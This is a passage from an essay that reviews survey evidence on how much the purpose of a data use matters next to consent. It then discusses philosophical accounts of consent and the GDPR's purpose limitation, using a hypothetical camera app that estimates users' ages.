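*The importance of purpose* (Grande, Mitra and colleagues, 2014) tested this most directly, in a survey of 3,064 American adults. Participants read about uses of patients' electronic health information for either research or marketing, with or without the patients' consent, and rated how appropriate the uses were from 1 to 10.

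Research without consent scored 5.65 on average, higher than marketing with consent, which scored 4.52. Overall, scores were about two points lower for marketing than for research and about one point lower without consent than with it, so purpose mattered roughly twice as much as consent.

Permission still mattered, though. Research without consent scored 5.65, barely above the middle of the scale (5.5). That was higher than marketing with consent but lower than research with consent, which scored as high as 7.06 in one version of the description.

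Consent also seems to have raised the score for marketing less than for research. The lowest average for any version was 3.81, for marketing without consent, so asking for consent can't have raised marketing's score by more than about 0.7. Since asking added about one point on average, it must have added more than that for research. This is a little surprising, because one might expect people to care most about permission for the uses they like least. Perhaps participants thought using medical records for marketing was inappropriate even when the patient had agreed.

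### How conjoint analysis works

When people rate one description at a time, they can say that everything matters. In *conjoint analysis*, a method common in market research, researchers show people combinations of features and work out from their answers how much each feature matters. In the most common version, people choose between two combinations.

Suppose a woman makes these three choices about who may use her health records:

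| Option A | Option B | Her choice |
|---|---|---|
| Research by a company, without consent | Marketing by a company, with consent | A |
| Marketing by a university, without consent | Marketing by a company, with consent | B |
| Research by a company, without consent | Marketing by a university, with consent | B |

Her choice in the top row shows that she cares more about purpose than consent. The middle row shows that she cares more about consent than about who uses the records. In the bottom row, consent and use by a university together outweigh the better purpose.

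One set of scores that fits her choices is four points for research instead of marketing, three for consent and two for a university instead of a company. The total is nine, so purpose has a weight of 44%, consent 33% and the user 22%. Other scores would also fit, such as five, four and two, so researchers collect many more choices and use a statistical model to narrow the scores down.

Researchers can't ask every participant about every scenario because there are too many combinations. *Consumer Willingness to Share Personal Digital Information for Health-Related Uses* had 324 possible scenarios, from nine types of information, three users, three uses and four health conditions.

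The weights depend on which options the researchers include. If they replaced marketing with improving hospital care, the woman would probably see less difference between the two purposes, and the weight of purpose would fall even though her views hadn't changed. In a survey of 3,336 adults about sharing their health records, purpose had a weight of 64%, the user 33% and the sensitivity of the data only 3%. But sensitivity meant only whether the records included genetic information about the person's cancer risk. It might have had more weight if the survey had included, say, psychiatric notes.

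### Choosing between uses that nobody agreed to

*US Privacy Laws Go Against Public Preferences and Impede Public Health* (Schmit, Giannouchos and colleagues, 2021) reports a survey of 504 American adults from February 2020. Each participant saw 12 pairs of data uses and chose the use in each pair they were more comfortable with. The researchers created the uses by combining four types of user, five purposes and four sources of data, then removed eight implausible combinations, which left 72. Every use involved reusing identifiable data without people's consent.

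The table shows the most and least popular option for each feature. A positive score means people preferred the option to the average for that feature.

| Feature | Most popular | Least popular | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Promoting population health (10.1) | Profit (-11.7) | 21.8 |
| User | University researchers (6.4) | Businesses (-4.5) | 10.9 |
| Source of data | Education records (2.2) | Economic activity (-1.8) | 4.0 |

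Purpose made twice as much difference as who used the data and about five times as much as where the data came from. But people's view of a purpose could depend on who was using the data. Participants disliked marketing by businesses and governments but slightly favoured it when a university did it. They also favoured identifying criminal activity when universities or nonprofit organisations did it, but not when governments or businesses did. They evidently trusted universities more than governments with this information, though it is unclear how they expected universities to use it.

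The survey by Schmit and colleagues shows that if their data is going to be used without their consent, people would much rather it was for public health than for profit. It can't establish the researchers' conclusion that there is strong public support for making data available for research and public health. Participants had to pick one use from each pair even if they objected to all 72, and the researchers acknowledge that even the most popular use might be unacceptable to them. Since none of the uses involved consent, the survey also can't show how much people would have preferred to be asked.

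### When permission matters more than purpose

In a 2019 survey of 350 American Facebook users, permission mattered more than purpose. Each person read 35 short descriptions of researchers using their Facebook data and rated how appropriate and how concerning each one was, from 0 to 100. In each description, the researchers asked for consent beforehand, told people afterwards or never told them. The purpose, type of content and field of research also varied, among other things.

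Asking people beforehand scored 4.4 points higher for appropriateness than never telling them, and telling them afterwards scored in between. None of the purposes, which included fighting terrorism and personalising adverts, differed significantly in appropriateness from improving the user's experience. A few, such as assessing people's mental health, were slightly more concerning.

All these effects are small, perhaps partly because of how the survey worked. People typically took a little over eight minutes to complete it, which left less than 15 seconds per description even if they spent no time on the other questions. Every description, including the ones about advertising, also began with researchers collecting data, so the contrast between good and bad purposes was weaker than in the health surveys. The results are therefore poor evidence that people don't care about purpose, but better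 evidence that people who know the purpose still care whether anyone tells them.

Hemphill, Schöpke-Gonzalez and Panda (2022), in *Comparative sensitivity of social media data and their acceptable use in research*, asked 1,018 people whether particular uses of their data were acceptable. Each yes-or-no question specified who would use the data, which data they would use and why. The odds of a yes were about 50% lower for journalists than for academic researchers, and about 25% lower for social media companies. People were also more accepting of research on social behaviour than of attempts to change their behaviour.

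The only use participants clearly rejected was journalists taking deleted posts for a story about natural disasters. They were divided over academics training facial recognition software on their uploaded pictures.

How sensitive people thought their data was didn't help predict what they would accept. But the researchers measured sensitivity by asking about online screen names, and someone can think a screen name isn't sensitive but still mind who reads their posts.

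The survey questions didn't vary whether researchers asked for consent. Participants generally accepted research with their social media data, but they preferred researchers to explain its benefits and ask for explicit permission. Hemphill and colleagues suspect that people accepted so many uses because the questions described them precisely, and that they would have been warier of a vague question about social media research. That would fit the idea that knowing the purpose makes people more accepting, but the survey didn't include a vague version for comparison.

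### If asking would spoil the research

Hemphill and colleagues recommend asking for consent whenever possible, but they warn that the people who agree may not be typical. In their survey, a sample of only those who agreed would have been more male, younger and more educated than the whole group. They cite a British study in which people became more willing to share data without explicit consent after learning that consent rules could bias public health research in this way.

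*Let's get the best quality research we can* (Hill, Turner and colleagues, 2013) comes closer than any of the surveys to testing whether an explanation can replace asking for consent. The study is much smaller than the citation suggests. The researchers invited about 320 men, and 19 of them, aged between 54 and 69, took part in three discussion groups.

All 19 said they would let researchers see their medical records if asked. They were evenly split over whether researchers could look without asking. Some thought the public benefit justified it, while others thought asking was a matter of courtesy.

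A researcher then explained *selection bias*, the distortion that arises when people who agree to take part differ from those who don't. He or she used diagrams and a real example, and the men could ask questions. Afterwards, the group as a whole was more accepting of research without consent, and some men no longer thought that researchers needed to ask. A few did not change their minds. One said that he understood the maths but "I would still like to be asked", and another wanted to be consulted first, whatever safeguards the researchers offered. Most of those who still wanted to know about the research were content with a chance to opt out.

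Hill and colleagues don't report how many men changed their minds, and they had no comparison group that discussed the subject without hearing about bias. The men had also just heard a researcher explain, during a 90-minute meeting, why asking for consent makes research harder, so some may have agreed partly out of politeness.

A larger study in Canada found no such shift. Willison, Swinton and colleagues (2008), in *Alternatives to project-specific consent for access to personal information for health research*, brought 98 people together for seven day-long discussions. A week beforehand, participants received a workbook with arguments for and against different approaches to consent. During the discussions, they recognised that asking everyone for consent could bias the results. Yet average support for using people's information unless they opted out fell from 0.44 to 0.18 on a scale from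 -3 to 3, a change small enough to be due to chance. Many participants changed their minds, but in both directions.

Hill and colleagues suggest that their explanation may have been more persuasive because it concentrated on selection bias. The Canadians also read both sides of the argument, which may also matter because people who hear only how consent hinders research will naturally think less of it than people who also hear its benefits.

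The argument the British men heard isn't always correct, either. *In Defence of informed consent for health record research* notes that consent requirements have biased the results of some studies but not others.

The argument also requires that asking would get in the way of the good purpose. This could be true of an age estimate that protects children. A 13-year-old who has signed up as an adult would probably refuse an age check, so a check that needed permission would miss the children it was meant to find. It isn't true of face filters, which work for the people who want them even if others refuse. Even for protecting children, the argument explains why a company might not let users refuse the check, but not why it wouldn't tell them about it.

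### Public benefit and profit

Willison and colleagues also asked participants what kind of permission they wanted for different uses of their information once the researchers had removed details that directly identified them. Two of the uses involved the same records of what doctors prescribe. In one, researchers would give doctors feedback to improve care. In the other, drug companies would use the records to target advertising at doctors.

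After the discussions, 48% were willing to let researchers use the records for improving care without asking first, although more than half of them wanted to know about it. Only 18% would allow this for marketing, and 57% thought nobody should use their information for marketing at all. The advertising would have gone to doctors rather than patients, so people weren't just trying to avoid more adverts. *Consent for use of personal information for health research*, a later survey that used the same two cases, had similar results. The most common answer for improving care was "Just use it", while over 40% ruled out marketing completely.

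A useful purpose didn't remove the objection to profit. Participants also considered research on tissue left over from surgery. If the researchers had no plans to sell a product, 18% were happy for them to use the information without telling anyone. That share fell to 4% if the aim was a better diagnostic test that somebody would sell for profit, and the share who wanted to give permission every time rose from 32% to 44%. Participants found it hard to explain why profit made them want more control.

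The British men approved of research by the National Health Service but objected to drug companies profiting from records that patients had shared for free. Their views of university researchers fell in between and depended on who funded the research. By the same reasoning, users might still object to a company estimating their ages to protect children if they think it also makes money from the estimates.

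### Does it matter more who gets the data?

Purpose made much less difference in a recent Belgian survey. In *Public Perceptions of Personal Data Spaces for Citizen-Centered Health Data Governance* (2026), 1,041 adults in Flanders read about a secure online vault in which they could keep their health data and decide who saw it. They then rated, on a five-point scale, how willing they were to share data in 12 scenarios. Willingness was 0.67 points lower for private organisations than for public ones, but no two types of purpose differed by more than 0.074 points.

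This seems to contradict the American results, but the researchers classified the purposes in a peculiar way. They labelled each purpose as a personal or public benefit and as commercial or non-commercial. In one scenario, people shared data on their medicine purchases to help a drug company market its products. The researchers counted this as a public benefit, though few participants are likely to have seen it that way. People may also infer the purpose from the recipient. Someone who reads that a drug company wants their data may assume that the purpose is profit, even if the description gives a different one. Some of the effect of purpose would then show up as an effect of the recipient.

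Participants in Van Schyndel and colleagues' study agreed more strongly that it was important to control who got their data (4.16 out of five) than that they wanted to know what it was for before sharing it (3.83). When they chose up to three reasons to use the vault, the most popular (38%) was that others could use their data only with their explicit consent. The description had emphasised consent, which may have encouraged this answer. Still, these participants don't seem to regard knowing the purpose as a substitute for deciding who gets their data.

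A British survey found greater willingness to share data. In *Willingness to Share Internet Use Data for Research on Early Disease Detection*, Derksen, Ramasawmy and colleagues (2026) asked 2,390 adults in July 2025 whether they would share data about their internet use, such as their search history. The researchers told a random third of participants that the data would help detect cancer early, and the others that it would help detect either heart disease or depression. When the purpose was detecting cancer, 77% were willing to take part, compared with 74% for each of the other two conditions.

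People who saw more benefit in sharing their data were much more likely to be willing to share it, though people who already want to share may also be more inclined to see benefits. Willingness also depended on the type of data. About three-quarters would share data from health apps, but only 52% to 57% would share their online purchases. Many didn't know what they were agreeing to, since 44% wrongly thought that internet use data included the content of their emails.

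These people were deciding whether to give researchers their data, so the survey is weak evidence of how they would feel if researchers took it without asking. The same limit applies to some other large majorities. In *Citizens, Research Ethics Committee Members and Researchers’ Attitude Toward Information and Consent*, about 90% of 387 citizens accepted research with identifiable health data, provided that the people it identified were informed and asked.

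Early detection of cancer is also about as good a purpose as there is. Most of the evidence that people will tolerate not being asked concerns health research, often by universities or hospitals they already trust. A video app that uses data to estimate ages is less popular than those institutions, and most people find its purpose less compelling.

### The people behind the average

An average score of 5.65 for research without consent could mean that nearly everyone is lukewarm, or that some people strongly approve and others strongly object. Other surveys suggest that opinions are divided. In *Sharing Government Health Data With the Private Sector*, 55% of participants wanted to share their information only if they had opted in, and about 63% of those people, or about a third of all participants, wanted to be asked every time. Around 13% didn't need to know about the sharing at all, and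 a similar number would have refused to share anything.

People can approve of the purpose and still want to be asked. *Giving something back*, a review of research from the United Kingdom and Ireland, describes two surveys in which most people (67.5% in one and 91% in the other) were happy for researchers to use their health records but still expected to be asked if the records identified them. When the records didn't identify anyone, between 49% and 84% were willing to do without consent, depending on the survey. For many people, anonymity may therefore do more than a good purpose to make asking unnecessary.

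A company could raise its average rating by finding a purpose that most users love, even if a third of users stayed just as angry about not being asked.

### What people say and what they do

All these results come from people's answers about imaginary situations. *Validating a willingness to share measure of a vignette experiment* (Kmetty and Stefkovics, 2025) compared Hungarian participants' answers with their behaviour. In May 2022, participants rated how likely they would be to give researchers their social media data in 12 imaginary studies. Nine months later, the researchers invited them to a real one. Of the 769 eligible people, 62% agreed on the consent form, but only 21% handed over their data.

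People who had said they were more willing were more likely to take part, but the correlation was a modest 0.28, so stated willingness accounted for about 8% of the variation in who donated. Stated willingness was also more closely related to people's attitudes, while actual participation was more closely related to characteristics such as age.

The imaginary studies varied the payment and the amount of data, among other things, but not the purpose, so Kmetty and Stefkovics can't show whether people's preference for research over marketing would hold in real life. Comparisons between purposes may be more reliable than the share of people who say they are willing, but the mismatch in Hungary is a reason not to assume this.

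The gap also doesn't mean that people are less willing to share data than they claim, because the effort of taking part kept willing people out of the Hungarian study. Participants had to download their data from Facebook and Google, upload it to another website and fill in a 30-minute questionnaire, and 24% gave up during the upload. An app that estimates users' ages without telling them requires no work from them, but those who object may have to find out about the estimate, search for a setting or delete the app, and that effort would keep unwilling people in the company's data.

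## Does accepting a known purpose amount to consent?

Suppose the user of the camera app reads in the news that the app estimates her age whenever the camera is open, and that the company does this to find teenagers who have signed up as adults. She shrugs and goes back to filming her dog. The company could argue that she has now consented:

1. She knows why the app analyses her face.
2. She doesn't mind, and she keeps using the app.
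3. Knowingly going along with something is consenting to it.
4. So she has consented to the analysis.

The argument has some appeal. If a friend takes a crisp from your bag while you watch and you carry on chatting, it would be odd to complain later that you never gave permission. Many users are resigned to data collection rather than content with it, so the second premise isn't true of them. But even if this user doesn't mind, the first and third premises are doubtful.

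### Does she need to know the purpose?

Codes of medical ethics treat purpose as something people have to know before they agree. The Nuremberg Code, which judges wrote in 1947 at the trial of Nazi doctors, requires researchers to tell people the purpose of an experiment, along with its nature, duration and dangers. *Informed Consent: What Must Be Disclosed and What Must Be Understood?* (Millum and Bromwich, 2021) describes a "standard view" that consent is valid only if people understand everything researchers have to disclose. This view would invalidate a lot of consent. The paper cites a survey of American cancer patients in clinical trials, in which 29% wrongly agreed that the treatment under study was already proven to be the best for their type of cancer, and another 40% were unsure.

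Millum and Bromwich don't think people need to know the purpose of a request to consent to it. They point out that you can agree to lend someone your car for an hour without knowing why they need it. In their view, people need to understand only that somebody is asking for their consent, how to give or refuse it, and what act the request covers. The bioethicists Franklin Miller and Alan Wertheimer don't require comprehension for valid consent at all, according to *Informed Consent, Fair Transaction, and Fond Remembrance*, a blog post from PRIMR, an American research ethics organisation.

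A person asking for consent may still have to disclose the purpose. On Millum and Bromwich's account, they must disclose a fact if they know it, have reason to think it matters to the decision, and judge that the other person would reasonably expect to hear it. Otherwise they could control the other person's decision by controlling the information. A company that wants an age estimate for advertising knows its purpose and has good reason to think users care about it.

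In *Informed Consent, Disclosure, and Understanding* (2020), Dougherty similarly concludes that researchers may have to disclose a study's purposes even if participants don't have to understand them. But Dougherty thinks people must understand the major risks and benefits, and the alternatives. In Dougherty's example, a refugee trapped under rubble gives a thumbs-up to a medic. They share no language, so the medic can't explain that moving the refugee carries a 50% risk of paralysis. Dougherty denies that the thumbs-up is valid consent, although the medic has done everything possible to explain.

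Purpose is harder to separate from risk with data. The main risks of an age estimate come from how it is used, such as to restrict an adult's account or choose which adverts to show a teenager, whereas a needle hurts about as much whatever the doctor's reasons. Someone who doesn't know the purpose of an age estimate may therefore not know its risks. On Dougherty's view, consent could then require some grasp of the purpose after all.

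Even if knowing the purpose is necessary for consent, it isn't enough. The user learned from the news what the estimate is for, but not that the company would treat her next video as a "yes". She doesn't meet the first condition on Millum and Bromwich's list, which is knowing that somebody is asking for her consent.

### Is a correct guess enough?

Most users won't have read the news story and will have to guess. In *Understanding, Communication, and Consent*, Millum and Bromwich (2018) discuss a relevant case in which a doctor asks a cancer patient, Miguel, to agree to an experimental injection and deliberately hides one of its risks. Miguel already knows about the risk from another source and agrees. Millum and Bromwich think his consent is valid. The doctor wronged him by trying to control his decision, but the attempt failed.

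By the same reasoning, a company's silence doesn't mislead a user who already knows the true purpose. But Miguel's doctor did ask him, while the company never asked the user, and a correct belief about the purpose can't make up for that.

Guessing a purpose correctly is also different from knowing it. A user who guesses that the estimate protects teenagers might have guessed face filters on another day and been just as content. A guess also gives her no promise to hold the company to, whereas the company would break its word if it told her that the estimate was for protecting teenagers and later used it for advertising.

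### What if she is wrong about the purpose?

Philosophers use *scope* to mean the range of actions that a person's consent permits. Sometimes the purpose is part of the scope. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a man who lets a doctor touch his testicles during a cancer examination. He plainly hasn't agreed to the doctor touching them for fun. When someone borrows your car, purpose matters less, unless the borrower brings it up. If he says he has to drive his mother to hospital but goes to the beach instead, you could fairly say you never agreed to that.

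A user's private understanding doesn't settle the scope of their consent. In *The Scope of Consent*, Dougherty argues that scope depends on certain evidence about how to interpret what the person did. Millum and Bromwich look instead at what the two sides succeeded in communicating. In their example, Vincent agrees that a doctor may put a needle in his arm to take a muscle sample. He is thinking of the thin needle used for blood tests, but the doctor's is so much bigger that he would have refused it. Whether he has consented depends on how broadly each of them meant or understood the word "needle".

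Their reasoning also applies to a request with a vaguely stated purpose. Suppose the app asks, "May we estimate your age to keep our service running well?", and the user taps "yes".

| What the company means | What the user understands | What she has consented to |
|---|---|---|
| Advertising | Any ordinary business use | Advertising |
| Any ordinary business use | Protecting teenagers | Protecting teenagers only |
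| Advertising | Protecting teenagers | Nothing |

On this account, her consent covers only what both sides understood, so a vague request can give the company less permission than it wanted. A company that wants permission for advertising would do better to name that purpose in its request.

Whether a mistaken user has consented also depends on why they are mistaken. In a case Dougherty discusses, a patient agrees to have his prostate removed because the physician hasn't told him that the operation will make him sterile. The physician can't rely on the patient's consent, because it results from this failure to tell him. If the physician had told him properly and he had chosen not to listen, the physician could rely on his consent. Dougherty thinks that people who tick a box to say they have read the terms take responsibility for their ignorance, if the terms are of reasonable length.

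A user who ignores a single clear line about advertising has probably consented to advertising. The case for consent is much weaker when a user skips a long privacy policy, especially one that, like TikTok's and Instagram's, wouldn't have made clear what the model was for.

The company might also lie. Philosophers disagree about when a lie undermines consent, and much of their debate concerns sex. *How not to think about deceptive sex* calls a concealed fact a "dealbreaker" if the person would have refused had they known it. Dougherty has argued that deceiving someone into sex is seriously wrong whenever the deception changes their decision. *Consent and Deception* replies that deception need not seriously undermine consent. Ordinary opinion seems closer to the reply, since the legal scholar Sommers found that people tend to view cases of deception as consensual.

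The idea of a dealbreaker gives sensible results for the age estimate. If the user would have agreed to advertising anyway, the lie was wrong but didn't change what she allowed. If she agreed only for the sake of protecting teenagers, she hasn't agreed to advertising. Taylor, in *Informed Consent, Autonomy, False Beliefs, and Ignorance*, denies that ignorance or false beliefs make a person's decision less autonomous. But even if her decision to let the company protect teenagers was autonomous, the company would still be using the estimate for something she hadn't agreed to.

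### Is going along with something a way of consenting?

The third premise has respectable support. In *Consent Does Not Require Communication*, Alexander, Hurd and Westen argue that consent is an attitude, which can change what others are permitted to do even if the person never expresses it. *Do you read me* describes consent as a state of mind in which a person is "going along with" a plan of action. It treats what people say and do as evidence of this state of mind, and observes that people often have consensual sex without communicating consent.

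If they are right, the user may have consented when she shrugged at the news. But she hadn't consented to any of the estimates the app made before that day, because she didn't know about them. The friend who wanders into her video hasn't consented either, nor has the friend's baby. The company also can't tell her apart from users who are resigned or who know nothing about the estimate. Millum and Bromwich argue that people should be judged by whether they had good reason to think they had valid consent. By that standard, a company that runs its model on everyone is at fault even if some users do consent.

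Others deny that an attitude is consent. Simmons (1979), in *Moral Principles and Political Obligations*, defines consent as giving someone a special right to act where normally only you are free to act, by expressing your intention to give that right. An outlaw who despises the government may have consented to its authority, and his hatred now would not undo that. In the same way, a user who tapped "yes" to an age estimate has consented even if they loathe it. A user who approves of the estimate but did nothing to permit it has not consented.

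The philosopher Joseph Raz's definition, quoted on the web page *Joseph Raz’s criticisms of Simmons’ definition of consent*, is a little easier to meet. For Raz, people consent when they do something believing that it will change what someone else may or must do, that it will do so because they believe this, and that observers will understand it that way. Raz gives the example of a park with a notice saying that everyone who enters must follow certain rules. Visitors usually enter to take a walk rather than to take on duties, but they may still believe that entering will bind them.

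If the app displayed a notice saying "By opening the camera, you let us estimate your age", a user who only wanted to film her dog could therefore consent on Raz's definition. The woman who read the news couldn't, because she doesn't believe that opening the camera gives the company permission for anything except filming.

### Can carrying on count as permission?

The company could accept that consent has to be expressed and reply that she expressed it by carrying on. Simmons agrees that people can consent by doing nothing. A chairman tells his board that next week's meeting will be on Tuesday instead of Thursday and asks for objections. Nobody speaks, so everyone has consented. Simmons thinks this tacit consent binds people just as firmly as saying "aye". But silence counts only under five conditions:

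- It is clear that the situation calls for consent, and the person knows it.
- There is a definite period for objecting, and the person knows how to object.
- The person knows when that period ends.
- Objecting is reasonably easy.
- Objecting doesn't have extremely bad consequences for the person.

Simmons illustrates the last two with a chairman who asks anyone with an objection to show it by lopping off an arm.

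The camera app fails the first three conditions. The company never tells the user that it wants her consent or invites her to object, and she has no time to object because the model is already running when the camera opens. Reading about the estimate in the news doesn't change this. She is like a board member who hears from a colleague that the meeting has moved but doesn't know that the chairman counts her silence as a vote.

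The fourth condition is less clearly met. She could deny the app access to her camera in a few seconds, but then she couldn't film, and the company might not recognise this as an objection to the age estimate.

Under Simmons's last condition, the consequences of refusing invalidate consent only if they are severe. A board member's fear that the chairman won't give him a lift to the station doesn't invalidate his silence. Critics of social media companies might object that leaving an app can mean losing touch with friends, but for most people losing a video app is closer to losing that lift than to losing an arm. Someone who earns a living from her videos has a better case. Simmons's entry in the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy also rules out consent obtained through an unfair bargaining advantage, which might apply to more users. Still, the fact that nobody asked users for consent is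 a stronger objection than the consequences of refusing.

The company's reasoning resembles that of John Locke, who held that people tacitly consent to a government by owning land, lodging in a house or even travelling on a highway in its territory. The political theorist Hanna Pitkin asked why anyone would stress consent if it includes "everything we do". Simmons replies to Locke that using a road may give a person obligations, but it isn't normally a way of agreeing to anything. Opening a camera isn't normally a way of agreeing to anything either.

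In *Locke, Simmons, and Consent*, Davis (2017) defends a more modest reading, in which tacit consent is a reasonable presumption that someone has actually consented, and evidence can overturn that presumption. Continued use might support it if users generally knew about the age estimate. But users can't see the model running, so the company has little basis for presuming that they knew.

It would not be very hard to meet Simmons's conditions. The app could show a message saying that from Monday it will estimate the ages of people who open the camera, in order to find users under 18, and that anyone who objects can tap a button and still film. A user who read this and did nothing would have consented tacitly. (Whether a law would recognise her inaction as consent is a separate matter.)

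### Four users

The table compares four adults who all believe that the estimate protects teenagers, and who all say that they don't mind it.

| | The app asks, and she taps "yes" | The app doesn't ask |
|---|---|---|
| **Her belief is true** | She consents to the estimate for that purpose. | She accepts the estimate, but consents only if consent is an attitude. |
| **Her belief is false: the estimate is for advertising** | It depends on why she is wrong. | She doesn't consent. |

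All four users would give the same comfort rating in a survey. The user whose belief is false and whom nobody asked shows most clearly why that rating shouldn't be treated as consent. Even if consent is just going along with a plan, she is going along with a different plan from the one the company is carrying out.

People can also believe that a purpose is worse than it is. A cynic might assume that an app estimates her age for advertising, and accept that, when the estimate is only used to protect teenagers. If the app asked to estimate her age without giving a reason, her "yes" probably covers protecting teenagers as well as advertising. If it didn't ask, she hasn't consented, but she has little to complain about except not being asked.

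### What if she would have agreed?

The company might argue that the users it didn't ask would have said yes. The obvious objection is that this isn't consent at all. Enoch (2017), in *Hypothetical Consent and the Value(s) of Autonomy*, illustrates the objection with a thirsty person, who isn't helped by the fact that there would have been water under other circumstances.

Another objection is that hypothetical consent adds no justification of its own. If the user would have agreed to the estimate because she wants teenagers to be safe, then their safety either justifies the estimate or doesn't, regardless of whether she would have agreed.

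Enoch nevertheless thinks that hypothetical consent sometimes matters. Two unconscious patients need a blood transfusion. One would agree if she were awake, and the other, a Christian Scientist, would refuse on religious grounds. Neither has said anything, and the transfusion might be equally good for both, but the doctor has a reason to hesitate over the second patient that doesn't apply to the first. The example also answers the claim that hypothetical consent adds nothing. The first patient might want to live because she is afraid of death or loves her family, but the doctor only needs to know that she would agree.

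In Enoch's account, asking for consent protects two things. One is *nonalienation*, which means that others don't treat you in ways that go against your deepest commitments. The other is *sovereignty*, which means having the last word on matters that are yours to decide. To illustrate sovereignty, Enoch imagines a daughter who refuses to pass the salt because she is worried about her parent's health. The parent has no deep commitment to salt, but whether to add it to their dinner is still their decision. What someone would have agreed to can show that an action respects their commitments, but it can't give them the last word.

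Most users probably have no deep commitments about age estimates, so the company's claim that they would have agreed answers a complaint that few of them have. Their complaint is more likely to be about sovereignty. Enoch cites the philosopher Japa Pallikkathayil's example of a colleague who would gladly lend you a book but would resent your taking it without asking. Some users may feel the same way about the use of their cameras.

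The company's claim that a user would have agreed may be false when deep commitments are involved. One interviewee, who has a non-binary child, was angry about TikTok's guesses about gender. Even if most users would have agreed to those guesses, it doesn't follow that this interviewee would have, just as a doctor can't assume that a Christian Scientist would consent to treatment because another patient would.

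The company could still argue that people have no right to stop others from guessing their age. People on a bus guess each other's ages without permission. This is a serious objection, because consent is needed only where someone has a right to refuse. But the company uses her phone to make its guess. She opened the camera to film, and she has at least a plausible claim to decide what else it does.

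### Could it be fair without consent?

If the safety of teenagers is what justifies the estimate, the company may do better to drop the claim about consent and argue from safety alone. People often act on such justifications. A lifeguard, for example, watches everyone in the pool without asking each swimmer, and it would be absurd to let one of them opt out.

The lifeguard's justification disappears if he is really working out who might buy sunscreen, even if every swimmer believes he is there to save lives. In the same way, whether the estimate is fair without the user's consent depends on its actual purpose, although her consent depends partly on what she believes that purpose to be.

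Benefit to the user herself isn't usually enough to justify collecting data without her consent. Dougherty allows people to act in someone's best interests when valid consent is impossible, as in John Stuart Mill's example of someone about to step onto an unsafe bridge with no time for a warning. An app has time to ask an adult whether she wants a helpful feature. Benefit to other people is a better reason for not letting her refuse, because her refusal could leave them unprotected. But the estimate has to work well enough to protect them, and the company should use no more data than it needs.

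The company might also argue that users owe it something for a free service. Simmons accepts that enjoying a benefit could create obligations of fairness or gratitude without consent. For example, a player who joins a baseball game may have to accept the umpire's decisions, although he never agreed to. But players know there is an umpire. A user who enjoys free videos may owe the company some patience with its adverts, but that doesn't mean she owes it whatever information it decides to take.

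Acceptance can be evidence for this defence. If nearly everyone who understands the age estimate finds it reasonable, then the burden on them is probably light and the benefit real. The surveys in which many people tolerated health research without consent provide this kind of evidence. Acceptance based on a false belief about the purpose does not, because people who approve of estimating age to protect teenagers may not approve of doing it for advertising.

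Even a large majority can't consent for everyone else, and its approval is no reason to keep the estimate secret. Lifeguards, for example, watch swimmers openly.

### What if consent hardly works anyway?

This may seem to hold the company to a standard that almost nobody meets. In *Privacy Expectations of Social Media Users*, Custers, van der Hof and Schermer report growing scepticism about relying on notices and consent for the use of data, citing the privacy scholar Daniel Solove among others. People get so many consent requests that they may not have time to consider each one, and many seem to agree to whatever appears.

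Helen Nissenbaum describes another problem, the *transparency paradox*. A notice that explains every use of the data is too long for people to read, let alone understand, but a short one leaves out details that matter. According to Dougherty, the philosophers Neil Manson and Onora O'Neill hold that valid consent requires successful communication, in which one side understands what the other has to disclose. By that standard, ticking a box very rarely counts as valid consent.

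Privacy policies do little to relieve these worries. Custers and colleagues drew up 17 criteria for consent, including whether the purposes are clear and whether the consent is up to date, and regard consent as flawed if it fails any of them. They then checked the policies of eight social media sites. All eight mentioned the purposes of using data, but the researchers did not record whether the policies made those purposes clear.

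The sceptics are right about long policies, but their arguments are weaker against a single question about a single use. "May we estimate your age from the camera to find users under 18?" is short, and it leaves out little if the company does nothing else with the estimate. The paradox returns when the company also uses the estimate for advertising, recommendations and research, because a short question is then misleading and one that covers every use is too long for users to read. A company can avoid this by using the data for fewer purposes.

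Consent also requires less understanding than some sceptics assume. If Millum and Bromwich are right, a person can validly agree to the age estimate without understanding everything the company has to tell her. Dougherty would also require her to understand the major risks, which is fair but much less demanding than understanding a whole privacy policy.

Scepticism about consent doesn't support the argument from acceptance. If people who tick a box understand too little to consent, people who have never seen a box are unlikely to understand more. Scepticism is a better reason to limit what companies may do with data, whatever their users agree to. Anyone setting such limits would need to know what the company does with the age estimates and who gains or loses as a result, and can't learn this by asking users whether they mind.

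## How do privacy laws treat purpose and expectation?

If the camera app tells users in advance that it will estimate their age and gives them an easy way to object, a user who reads the message and does nothing may have consented in the moral sense. She has not consented under EU law, but Singapore's law could treat her as though she had.

Laws also differ over a user who sees no message and correctly guesses what the estimate is for. Depending on the country and the company's legal grounds, her understanding of the purpose may be necessary for consent, partly replace it or make no difference. (Lawyers could argue about whether a company "collects" an estimate that never leaves the phone. The examples below assume that each law applies.)

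### Consent in the EU

Under Article 4(11) of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), people must consent freely, to something specific, knowing what they are agreeing to, and through a statement or a "clear affirmative action". Silence, inactivity and pre-ticked boxes do not count as consent, according to the regulation's recitals, which are introductory notes that help courts interpret it. Under recital 42, people must know at least who will use their data and for what purposes.

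EU law is therefore stricter than Millum and Bromwich's view that people can consent to a request without knowing its purpose. In practice, though, the company mainly has to explain the purpose clearly, and doesn't have to test whether each user understood it. A user who taps "yes" under a short, honest explanation has probably consented even if she barely glanced at it. But the company does have to ask, because a user doesn't consent just by knowing exactly what the estimate is for.

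That doesn't make the estimate illegal, because consent is only one of six legal grounds for using personal data under Article 6(1). Another is *legitimate interests*, which permits some uses if the person's interests don't override the company's. The law firm Morgan Lewis' *GDPR* (2024) describes this as by far the most popular ground.

### Holding a company to its purpose

Whatever ground a company chooses, Article 5(1)(b) requires it to collect data for specified, explicit and legitimate purposes, and not to use the data later in ways incompatible with them. This rule, called *purpose limitation*, binds the company to the purpose it stated, whatever users believed. If the company said that the estimate was for protecting teenagers, it can't defend using it for advertising by showing that cynical users had assumed it would.

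Some new uses are compatible with the original purpose. To decide which, Article 6(4) tells companies to consider:

- any link between the old purpose and the new one
- the context in which the company collected the data, especially its relationship with the person
- what kind of data it is
- what the new use could do to the person
- safeguards, such as encryption

If the company has been estimating ages to protect teenagers, checking whether those estimates are accurate looks compatible with that purpose. Using them for advertising doesn't, because advertising has little to do with safety, some of the people affected are children, and encryption wouldn't stop the company's own advertising department from using the data. Under recital 50, users' reasonable expectations also count. A company can avoid the compatibility test by getting consent for the new purpose.

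### The test for legitimate interests

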